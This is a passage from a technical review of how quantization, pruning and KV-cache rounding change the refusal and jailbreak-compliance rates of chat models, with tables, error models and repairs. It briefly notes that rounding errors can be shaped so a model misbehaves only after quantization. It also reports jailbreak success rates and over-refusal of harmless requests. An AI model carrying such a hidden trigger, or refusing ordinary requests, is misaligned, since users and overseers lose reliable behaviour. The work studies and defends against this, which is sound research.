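| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the two changes in bold were significant among the 4-bit results. For Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% (interval for the change +2.8 to +9.8). For Llama-3.2-3B, compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% (interval −14.0 to −6.2). The Qwen figures may underestimate the rise. Kaya also labelled a sample of the replies by hand, without knowing which copy had written them, and the rise was 19.4 points by these labels, though with a wide interval (6.0 to 33.4).

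Reversing about 10% of all decisions at random would raise a rate of 18.0% to 24.2%, so the Qwen result could be noise. The Llama result is harder to explain that way, because random reversals would raise a rate of 45.0% toward 50%, not lower it. Both calculations assume that every decision is equally easy to reverse, which isn't true of real models.

Llama also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks (up from 9.5% to 15.2%), but its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests barely changed (from 17.2% to 16.8%). The extra caution seems to depend on a request's style, whether or not the request is harmful. However, only 22 of the 210 answers to the harmless jailbreak-style requests changed, 17 toward refusal and 5 away from it, and Kaya didn't correct this comparison for multiple tests.

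Results for Qwen3-4B show how a smaller test can mislead. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the model's 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction. The copy may still lean slightly toward compliance, since it also complied 3.8 points more often on a separate benchmark and refused fewer of the harmless jailbreak-styled requests.

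### Rounding errors with a different pattern

To find out what caused the two significant shifts, Kaya built copies of the model with artificial rounding errors. If rounding changes a weight from 0.34 to 0.30, its error is −0.04. A mirrored copy adds the opposite error and stores 0.38. A half-size error gives 0.32 and a doubled one gives 0.26. A shuffled copy gives each weight the error of another weight in the same group of 64, and a random copy replaces the errors with noise of the same overall size in each row of weights. The mirrored, shuffled and random copies, called matched perturbations, change the model by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in a different pattern.

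If the model had its own tendency to shift in one direction, all of these copies should shift that way. If only the size of the errors mattered, errors of equal size should have equal effects. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, opening its own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
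| Shuffled (three copies) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random (three copies) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The direction in which each model moved depended mostly on the particular error. The six shuffled and random copies averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average differed significantly from zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the error changed the shift roughly in proportion.

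A first-order approximation accounts for most of this. For a small change in the weights,

$$\text{change in margin} \approx \sum_i g_i\, e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the error in weight $i$, and $g_i$ measures how strongly the margin between complying and refusing responds to that weight. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and halving every error halves it. Random errors make the sum zero on average, but any single set of errors will usually leave it somewhat above or below zero. In the margin decomposition, the average of this sum over all prompts is the offset $b$, and each new build draws a new one.

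The approximation doesn't explain all of Llama's shift. An effect that depends only on the sign of the error should reverse exactly in the mirrored copy. The part of the shift that reverses is half the difference between the two copies' shifts, $(-10.3 - 3.7)/2 = -7.0$, and the part that doesn't is half their sum, $(-10.3 + 3.7)/2 = -3.3$. About a third of Llama's shift could therefore be a general tendency to refuse more when something disturbs its weights, although the interval for that part runs from −6.6 to 0.0.

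Results from other formats give some support to such a tendency. Llama also complied less often in MXFP4, a different 4-bit format (−16.0 points), and after GPTQ (−5.2 points). The MXFP4 error was almost unrelated to the simple rounding error (cosine similarity 0.07), so the first-order approximation gives no reason to expect the two to change compliance in the same direction. But AWQ and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M had no significant effect on Llama, and their estimates were slightly positive.

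The controls also don't show that rounding errors in general act differently from random errors. Kaya ran them only for the two cases where a shift had already appeared, so it isn't surprising that the real error had a larger effect than any of the six controls. One copy of Llama with random errors complied 6.5 points more often than the original, which was significant on its own, and the six controls' results spanned almost 14 points. The real error could be an extreme draw from the same distribution as the controls. Kaya's intervals describe variation between prompts, not between sets of random errors, and six sets are too few to show how extreme the real error was.

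*Bits or permutations?* reports that random noise had similarly inconsistent effects on the preference for slot A. Kaya cites Gong and colleagues (2024), who found that artificial errors of equal size affected general task performance the way quantization did in some model families but not in others.

Neither the number of bits nor the usual quality check predicted which builds would shift. MXFP4 damaged Qwen's predictions of ordinary text more than any other format did, but it barely changed how often Qwen continued into harmful content (−0.7 points). AWQ raised that rate by 4.8 points, while Q4_K_M lowered it by only 1.2 points, although it changed the label on 15.8% of prompts. The half-size error barely affected Llama's predictions of ordinary text but cut compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. Because the effect depends on the particular error, people can deliberately shape rounding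 errors so that a model misbehaves only after quantization.

The refusal direction didn't reliably predict the shifts either. In both models, the real error moved activations at the start of the reply the way the change in behavior would suggest, and the mirrored error moved them the opposite way. But across 15 builds of Qwen, movement along this direction didn't correlate significantly with change in compliance. One random error moved Qwen's activations nearly as far as the real error did without making it more compliant. For Llama the correlation was barely significant, and the doubled error, which had the largest effect on behavior, moved activations the wrong way.

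All of these results come from small models that always output their most likely next word. Kaya's controls cover one test for each of two models, and the judge that labelled most of the replies was itself a 4-bit model. The findings explain why audits of different builds of the same model can give different results, but they don't show how common such shifts are in larger models.

### Measures of size

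Researchers more often measure how far a copy has moved from its original than which way. Felicio examined 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 language models and compared each copy's probabilities for the next token with the original's. The total variation between the two is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|,$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token $v$. If the original gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the copy gives them 45% and 55%, the total variation is 0.15. Averaged over a text, it came remarkably close to the share of positions where the most likely token changed. The median ratio of changed choices to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29.

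The total variation can match the share of choices that change. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and the probability of its chosen answer is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If compression moves each probability by 10 points, up or down at random, the total variation is about 0.10. A fifth of the choices started below 60%, and half of those fall below 50%, so 10% of all choices change.

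Suppose instead that compression moves every probability 10 points toward A, and that the original chose A and B equally often. The total variation is still 0.10. A tenth of the choices were for B with a probability below 60%, and all of them change to A, so churn is again 10%. But the copy answers A 10 percentage points more often, whereas the random version produced no net shift. Total variation and churn are the same in both cases, so they can't show a direction of failure.

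Felicio's best evidence for symmetry is the near-even split at close calls, where the share of leads that narrowed was between 48.8% and 52.3% in 90% of the configurations. But in the same example, where every probability moves toward A, the lead also narrows in half of the cases, those where B was ahead. A model could therefore develop a strong default answer and still produce a figure of 50%. To detect the default, the margin must always be calculated as A minus B, or refusing minus complying, regardless of which answer was ahead.

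*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) has the same limitation. It studied two language models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. After 4-bit quantization, tokens chosen by a margin below 0.1 changed 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other. The paper takes this as evidence that the disturbance has no preferred direction. These rates show that near ties were about as likely to change as not, but they don't show which tokens replaced the old ones.

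Changed token choices also differ in how they affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of tokens on a set of math problems. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while another pruning method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8 points.

### Shrinking margins

*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) appears to contradict Felicio. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, Wu and colleagues found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size, and that the fitted shrinkage predicted how many decisions would change in 16 models, with a median error of 1.0 point.

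The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because proportional shrinkage is hardest to detect where margins are small. Suppose quantization removes 10% of every margin and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A margin of 5 loses 0.5 on average, so it ends up smaller in 84% of cases. A margin of 0.2 loses only 0.02 on average and ends up smaller in about 52% of cases, which is hardly distinguishable from 50% with Felicio's method. But at a margin of 0.5, the figure would be 54%, higher than in nearly all of Felicio's configurations. Felicio's results are therefore compatible with mild shrinkage or with shrinkage confined to confident choices, but not with strong shrinkage everywhere.

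Other measurements suggest that shrinkage depends on the model and the method. Khan and Tiwari found almost no shrinkage in Laya when they rounded its weights to between 3 and 8 bits. Apart from a roughly constant drop, which reached 0.43 at 4 bits, the margins kept 95 to 101% of their size. This drop doesn't necessarily show a lean toward any answer, because they measured each margin as the score of the original model's choice minus that of its strongest rival. With several rivals, noise alone will often raise one of them and so lower the margin.

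Shewale and colleagues, by contrast, found that margins shrank strongly in their smallest reward model after simple 4-bit rounding. On average, a margin changed by −0.41 times its original value, so it kept about 59% of its size. The fitted offset was close to zero. Adding shrinkage and an offset to the noise formula improved its predictions for new comparisons in only 17 of 30 settings.

A model's margins may shrink severely while few of its decisions change. When Khan and Tiwari deleted the top eight of Laya's 28 layers, its margins shrank to roughly a ninth of their former size, but only 2.4% of its decisions changed on questions like those it was trained on. Total variation was a misleading guide to how many decisions changed when layers were deleted. For rounding, the number of changed decisions was close to the total variation, as Felicio had found for language models, but for deleted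 layers the median ratio of changed decisions to total variation was only 0.07. Deleting layers made the probabilities much flatter but left the ranking of the options mostly the same.

### When changed decisions do harm

The curves Shewale and colleagues measured for reward models come close to the noise formula. When they divided each model's margins by its own noise level, six models of different sizes followed nearly the same curve. Small models changed more decisions because more of their margins were close to zero. In the smallest Qwen3 reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 24.9% of the margins lay within two noise units of zero, compared with 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

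The curve fits less well for chat models acting as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B after simple 4-bit rounding, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Some changed despite margins of three to five noise units, where normally distributed noise should almost never reverse a decision.

Shewale and colleagues also tested which way the changes went by counting how often quantization made a reward model start preferring a wrong solution or start rejecting one. Each problem had one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. Skywork and GRM are two families of reward models.

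| Quantization | Models | Newly fooled | Newly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 4-bit rounding | Four Skywork models | 146 | 54 |
| Simple 4-bit rounding | Two GRM models | 51 | 31 |
| NF4, another 4-bit format | Four Skywork models | 73 | 35 |
| NF4, another 4-bit format | Two GRM models | 13 | 41 |

Random change can make such counts lopsided. In the tests of scalar reward models, 68 to 84% of the close comparisons were correct to begin with, so noise could reverse more right decisions than wrong ones. The wrong ones were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to change, but there were fewer of them. This imbalance can explain an excess of newly fooled decisions. It doesn't easily explain why NF4 made the GRM models harder to fool, unless most of their close comparisons started out wrong, so NF4 seems to have shifted the two families in opposite directions.

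Chat models acting as judges differed in the same way. With the same quantizer and problems, Qwen2.5-7B became easier to fool and Mistral-7B harder. Shewale and colleagues tried to predict the direction of harm on these problems from the average change in margins on an ordinary benchmark. The sign of that change was right in 15 of 19 settings, but it was negative in all 19, so always predicting harm would have been just as accurate.

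### The same inputs, in different directions

Builds differ in the direction of their failures, but they tend to get worse on the same inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied several 3-bit and 4-bit methods to four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much each build's loss rose on each of 10,000 web documents. For 50 pairs of methods applied to the same model, the average correlation between these rises was 0.82. They also listed the 1,000 worst-affected documents for each method. The average overlap implies that two such lists shared about 675 documents, compared with about 100 expected by chance.

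Chang and colleagues found that documents with unusually small activations in the last layers of the original model lost the most at 3 bits, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 for the four models. They expected the opposite, since larger activations should magnify errors in the weights they multiply. They attribute the result to the rescaling that most layers first apply to their inputs. Documents with few extreme activations start with smaller values but end up with larger ones after rescaling, and these magnify the rounding errors layer after layer. Rare documents weren't more vulnerable, and well-known facts were affected as well as obscure ones, which agrees with the tests on PopQA.

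Loss can rise whichever way a model's outputs move, so an input can be fragile in many builds without moving the same way in each. Felicio's analysis shows why. The KL divergence, which measures the overall difference between two sets of probabilities, grows with the square of a small disturbance, so reversing the disturbance leaves it about the same, whereas a margin changes in proportion to the disturbance, so reversing the disturbance reverses the change. Kaya's mirrored copies fit this analysis. Both the real error and its mirror image made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, but their estimated effects on compliance had opposite signs.

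Three requests might have refusal margins of +0.2, −0.2 and +3. A build that adds 0.3 to every margin changes the response to the second request from compliance to refusal, while a build that subtracts 0.3 changes the response to the first from refusal to compliance. The third request is still refused in both. The first two are fragile in either build, but the build determines which one changes and in which direction.

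A close margin is a useful warning that a decision may change. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a 9B model whose original version was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86 to 90% of the decisions that changed at 4 bits. Khan and Tiwari found that 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of Laya's decisions on familiar kinds of question and 21.4% on public benchmarks, where far more of its margins were small. Of the 171 benchmark answers that changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another.

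*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. An agent that often picks the wrong tool before quantization probably faces many close choices, so its failure rate before quantization indicates how much quantization will hurt it. Two Qwen models that almost never picked the wrong tool beforehand either barely changed or worsened by about one percentage point.

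A model's answers to one type of input can be especially likely to change without shifting in a consistent direction. One of Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests included requests that fit none of the available categories. The 4-bit builds of the 9B model changed their answers to 2.0 to 2.6% of these requests, compared with 0.2% of ordinary ones. Some changes were from recognizing that a request didn't fit to assigning it a category, and others were the reverse, so the share of these requests that the model recognized didn't measurably fall.

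## Measurements inside compressed models, and what repairs show

Behavioral tests can show that a compressed model refuses less often, but not where in the network the change begins. Measuring the model's activations can help locate the change, and so can repairs. If restoring one part of a model brings its refusals back, damage to that part was probably a cause. Both kinds of evidence have the same weakness as most audits, which is that researchers have usually checked the results only on harmful requests.

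### The refusal direction after compression

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested compressed copies of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found that every copy still had a refusal direction. For each copy, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the candidate that best disabled refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added.

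In the quantized copies, made with AWQ and the 8-bit method LLM.int8(), the best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original direction. Pruning half of the weights changed the direction much more. The table shows this similarity for the pruned copies and how often the models complied with harmful requests, first in plain form and then with a string of characters added to break refusal. Wanda prunes the weights that contribute least on a sample of text, so its results depend on the sample.

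| Model | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests | With added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2, smallest weights pruned | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-2, Wanda with refusals as sample | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda with general instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-3, original | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda with refusals as sample | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
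| Llama-3, Wanda with general instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the changed direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones, but their figures only partly support this. Two of the pruned Llama-2 copies had almost equally altered directions, yet one complied with 60% of plain requests and the other with 17%. In both models, the Wanda copy whose direction stayed closer to the original was easier to attack with an added string. They reported no attack rates for the quantized copies, so the evidence that quantized models are safer comes from earlier studies.

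The similarities may also be low partly because they compare directions from different layers or token positions. In the only pruned copy where the best direction came from the same layer and token position as before pruning, the similarity was 0.90.

### What an unchanged direction can hide

A quantized model can keep its refusal direction and still refuse less often, because the direction is only the difference between two averages. If compression adds the same shift $\delta$ to the averages for harmful and harmless requests, the shift cancels:

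$$(\mu_{\text{harmful}} + \delta) - (\mu_{\text{harmless}} + \delta) = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Suppose activations along the refusal direction average 10 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, and the model refuses above 6. If rounding lowers every activation by 2, the averages become 8 and 0. The difference is still 8, so the direction looks intact, but a harmful request that used to reach 7 now reaches 5, and the model answers it. This shift is the offset in the margin decomposition, and the similarity score doesn't measure it. Kaya avoided this problem by measuring how far activations moved along the direction, but that didn't reliably predict how behavior changed either.

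Attacks on the AWQ copy of Llama-2-7B suggest that behavior can change even when the direction is intact. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same model and method under six sampling settings. In all six, attacks succeeded more often than on the original model, by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points at 4 bits. The increase was nearly as large at 8 bits (3.4 to 15.9 points), where the rounding steps are only about a seventeenth as wide, so something other than rounding may have contributed.

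### Rounding the KV cache

Compression can also affect the numbers a model stores while it runs. A language model produces one token at a time, and each layer uses information from earlier tokens in a step called attention. Every earlier token has a key, which the model compares with the current token to measure how relevant the earlier one is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Programs store these keys and values in the **KV cache** to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In long conversations the cache takes up most of the memory, so developers round its contents to fewer bits without changing the weights.

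*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* examines the effect in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The 1,894 test prompts include harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, harmless and harmful ones from a benchmark called XSTest, and instructions about formatting. The main measure is the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance:

$$\frac{\text{requests the original refuses and the copy answers}}{\text{requests the original refuses}}.$$

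No number of bits was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B began to lose its refusals at 6 bits, whereas Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost 98.4% at 2 bits. The problem also appeared in ordinary serving software. In vLLM, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 7 of 99 refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 30 with another.

The paper's main example of a hidden loss is Mistral-7B. With a 4-bit cache, its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original, yet 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench turned into compliance. That percentage doesn't count requests that the model answered before and refused afterwards. Mistral originally refused 328 of the 520 requests and lost about 50 of those refusals, but it still refused 322 requests with the compressed cache, so it must have begun to refuse about 44 that it used to answer. The overall refusal rate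 fell only from 63.1% to 61.9% because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

The paper argues that perplexity stays steady because refusal depends on a few directions in the activations, which noise can damage while barely changing the average over all directions. For Mistral, a simpler explanation may be enough. The original model answered more than a third of these harmful requests, so many of its decisions to answer or refuse may have been close, and close decisions can flip either way without much effect on ordinary text.

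### Three kinds of change

XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so it can help show the direction of a change. The table gives refusal rates before and after rounding the cache.

| Model and cache | Perplexity | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (HarmBench) | Harmless (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.2 → 5.4 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 35.6% → 33.4% | 7.2% → 6.8% |
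| Mistral-Small-24B, 3 bits | 10.0 → 12.0 | 98.1% → 97.3% | 63.4% → 78.1% | 12.0% → 22.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 5.3 → 6.7 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 44.1% → 33.4% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 5.5 → 27.4 | 96.9% → 55.8% | 63.1% → 35.3% | 7.2% → 52.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 2 bits | 5.3 → 225 | 91.9% → 16.9% | 44.1% → 15.9% | 2.0% → 85.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.5 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 62.5% → 18.1% | 4.8% → 97.2% |

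At 3 bits, Mistral-Small refused more of both the HarmBench requests and the harmless ones. Random reversals would have lowered its HarmBench refusal rate toward 50%. The paper's main measure barely captures this shift toward refusal, because only 2.5% of the HarmBench refusals turned into compliance.

Yi-1.5-9B moved the other way at 3 bits. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell further below 50%, which random reversals can't explain either. Its refusal rate on harmless requests couldn't fall much below 2.0%, so it's unclear from this test whether the model became more compliant in general or just worse at recognizing harm. Phi-3.5-mini largely stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing about half of the harmless requests and between a third and just over half of the harmful ones.

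At 2 bits, Yi's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it also complied with far more harmful ones. The 2-bit copy refused harmless requests much more often than harmful ones, including within XSTest. The original refused 76.5% of the harmful requests there, and 54.9% of those refusals disappeared, so the copy refused at most 58% of them, even if it refused every one the original had answered. The paper interprets the changes as a loss of the ability to tell the two kinds apart, rather than a shift in one direction, but that loss alone would make the model refuse both about equally often.

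Broken text may account for part of this strange result. People who checked a sample of the labels for other models were told to count garbled replies as refusals. If the automatic judge did the same, a model that could no longer write would appear to refuse harmless requests. But that wouldn't explain why its replies to harmful requests mostly counted as compliance. Neither this copy nor the 4-bit Qwen failed silently, since perplexity alone would have revealed both failures.

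### Large and small channels

The paper traces much of the damage to differences in scale within the cache. A few channels (positions in a key or value) have much larger ranges than the rest. When all channels share one step size, the channel with the largest range determines it.

Suppose one channel runs from 0 to 15, another runs from 0 to 0.45, and both share a 4-bit grid. The grid has 15 steps, so each step is 1. Rounding changes values in the large channel by at most 0.5, about 3% of its range, but turns every value in the small channel into 0. If harmful requests typically produce 0.40 in the small channel and harmless ones 0.10, rounding erases the difference. With its own scale, the small channel would have a step of 0.03, and the two values would become 0.39 and 0.09.

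This mechanism predicts that the model will stop distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, but the direction of its errors depends on where the values fall on the grid. If the model refuses when the small channel exceeds 0.25, it will now answer everything. If harmful and harmless requests had instead produced 0.90 and 0.60, with a cutoff of 0.75, both values would have rounded to 1 and the model would refuse everything.

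To see how much shared scales matter, the researchers took the layer where rounding caused the most lost refusals and rounded it alone to 3 bits, first with one scale and then with one per channel. Separate scales prevented all of the loss in Gemma-2-9B but only 54.5% of it in Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers infer that Qwen's refusals depend partly on the large channels themselves. Rounding the largest 5% of channels in Qwen's first layer reversed 31.2% of refusals, against 6.2% for a random 5%, which supports this inference.

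The researchers also measured how much of the rounding error lay along the refusal direction. It was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was also about 4.5 times as large, which accounts for more than half of the difference. They reported the error without its sign, so we can't tell from it whether rounding pushed the models toward refusal or compliance.

Errors from different layers can partly cancel. Rounding Mistral's first seven layers to 3 bits reversed 34 of 38 refusals, while rounding all 32 layers reversed only 23. Rounding the later layers brought some refusals back, which suggests that not every layer's error pushed the model toward compliance. This fits Kaya's approximation of a shift as the sum of many small pushes in both directions, although errors at 3 bits are too large for it to be exact.

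### Repairs that restore precision or strengthen refusal

The table compares several repairs. "Lost" is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance, and "attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded. None of these tests counted refusals of harmless requests.

| Repair | Model | Before repair | After repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the refusal direction in one layer | Llama-2, smallest weights pruned | 60% attacks (original 16%) | about 48% | Zeros filled in again in one layer |
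| One scale per 64 channels | Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit cache | 91.8% lost | 2.7% | About 3% more cache memory |
| One scale per 64 channels | Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit cache | 90.3% lost | 88.2% | About 3% more cache memory |
| First two layers at 16 bits | Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit cache | 90.3% lost | 1.9% | 7% more cache memory |
| Selected weights at 16 bits | Llama-2, 4-bit AWQ | 42.4% attacks (original 25.1%) | 25.0% | More memory for weights |
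| Training on the original's replies | Llama-2, 4 bits | 42.2% attacks (original 0.3%) | 1.8% | 1.2 GPU-hours |

Chhabra and Khalili's repair, in the first row, changes the weights of one layer so that it writes more strongly along the original refusal direction. The pruned model regained only about a quarter of what it had lost, and accuracy on five general tests moved by at most 2 points. In a copy of Llama-2 that was pruned with Wanda and had lost almost nothing on plain requests, the same repair cut successful attacks from 17% to about 10%, below the original model's 16%. The repair therefore seems to add refusal whether or not pruning had removed any, so its success is weak evidence about why pruned models fail.

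The cache repairs are better evidence of where the damage starts. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at full precision restored nearly all of its refusals, but keeping two layers chosen based on their attention patterns left 88.9% of refusals lost. Both repairs used the same extra memory, so the choice of layers must have made the difference, and Qwen's damage enters at the start of the network.

Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale barely helped Qwen, but KIVI, a method that gives every key channel its own scale, cut the share of refusals Qwen lost at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%. Shared scales therefore caused much of the loss, at least at 4 bits. At 2 bits, Qwen still lost 62.1% of refusals with KIVI.

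Mistral-7B had no real shift for such a repair to correct, and the effect is more accurately described as reduced noise. With KIVI at 4 bits, the model lost about 31 refusals and gained about 30, compared with 50 and 44 before the repair. Both kinds of change became rarer, while the total number of refusals stayed nearly the same. By the paper's main measure, however, KIVI recovered more than a third of the model's lost alignment.

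### Repairs that train the model

Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, sends the same prompts to the original and the quantized model. It treats the original's reply $y_w$ as the better one and the quantized model's reply $y_l$ as the worse one, then trains the quantized model to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

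Here $p_0$ is the quantized model before the repair, $p$ is the model during training, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ have the same roles as in negative preference optimization. Training updates only the weights that the pruning method SNIP scores as most important.

| Share of weights updated | Successful attacks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
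| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that a limited set of weights is critical for safety. But 60% is a large share, and they don't report what happens when the training updates a random 60% instead. Selecting weights clearly saves time, but that may be its only benefit, since the same kind of training without selection made the models about equally safe.

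It is also uncertain whether rounding caused the damage that Q-resafe repaired. Some of the quantization methods tested include further training. After one of them, QLoRA, trained Llama-2 on harmless conversations, attacks succeeded 42.3% of the time at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit model should have been much safer. Budathoki and colleagues also found that ordinary further training can weaken refusal. Q-resafe may therefore mostly undo the effects of further training.

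The AWQ repair in the earlier table involves no training and is easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues kept the critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the others, which brought attack rates back close to the original model's in all six sampling settings. This suggests that lost precision had changed the rates. But by default, they treat 60% of the weights as critical. If they did so here, the "4-bit" model would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of its memory saving.

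A developer can also prepare a model before anyone compresses it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a stage after ordinary safety training. They move the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\beta$ along a random direction $v$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compare the losses $f$ at the two points:

$$\frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

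Repeated steps based on this estimate lower the average loss around the weights, not just at a single point. The aim is to reduce the robustness gap, the average rise in loss when noise of size $\rho$ disturbs the weights. For small noise, the gap is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. With one weight and noise of 0.1, the gap is 0.5 if the curvature is 100 and 0.02 if it is 4. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one sufficiently small step reduces the gap on average. They report that a few steps made safety behavior more robust with modest extra training.

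This approach fits the idea that safety behavior is fragile to disturbances in any direction. Opposite disturbances cancel in the average, so the training doesn't target the offset of any particular build. It should make such offsets smaller if it makes refusals less sensitive to changes in the weights. It could also work by making the model refuse a wider range of requests, which would give its refusals larger margins. Liu and colleagues measure attack success, perplexity and general ability in disturbed models, none of which would reveal a wider range of refusals.

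They also found that SNIP scores, which Q-resafe uses to choose weights, don't follow the same pattern across layers as the loss of safety under noise or rounding. So the weights that matter most to a model's refusals may not be the ones that most need protection from rounding.

### Restored refusal and over-refusal

An experiment with copied weights shows why repairs need harmless prompts. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, copying the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) made the model refuse 17 to 27 of 30 harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. Copying the attention layers made it refuse only 2 to 10.

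The new feed-forward layers also caused over-refusal. The model with these layers refused 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the copy with new attention layers refused none. Zong and colleagues had chosen requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so the model with new feed-forward layers inherited about a third of these mistakes. This test doesn't measure how often it would refuse everyday requests. The second pair, built on Llama-3.1-8B, showed no over-refusal, but that test had only five harmless requests.

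In both pairs, feed-forward layers 8 to 11 were the most useful for restoring refusal. In the cache study, by contrast, rounding did the most harm at the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and the fourth of Llama-3.1-8B. Protecting an early layer may therefore work because it gives later layers a clean input, even if refusal depends more on those later layers. Copying more layers did not always help. Some selections made the model refuse more harmful requests, or fewer harmless ones, than copying the whole feed-forward stack did.

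None of these repairs directly tests for an offset. Iofinova and colleagues tested for one in image classifiers by moving a cutoff, and a similar test is possible in a chat model. An experimenter could add the same small amount of the refusal direction to every activation and measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests. If some amount returned both rates to their original levels, an offset would be the likely cause. Mistral-Small with a 3-bit cache would be a good candidate because its refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. This adjustment should not repair Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits, since any change large enough to restore its refusals of harmful requests would probably make it refuse most harmless ones too.
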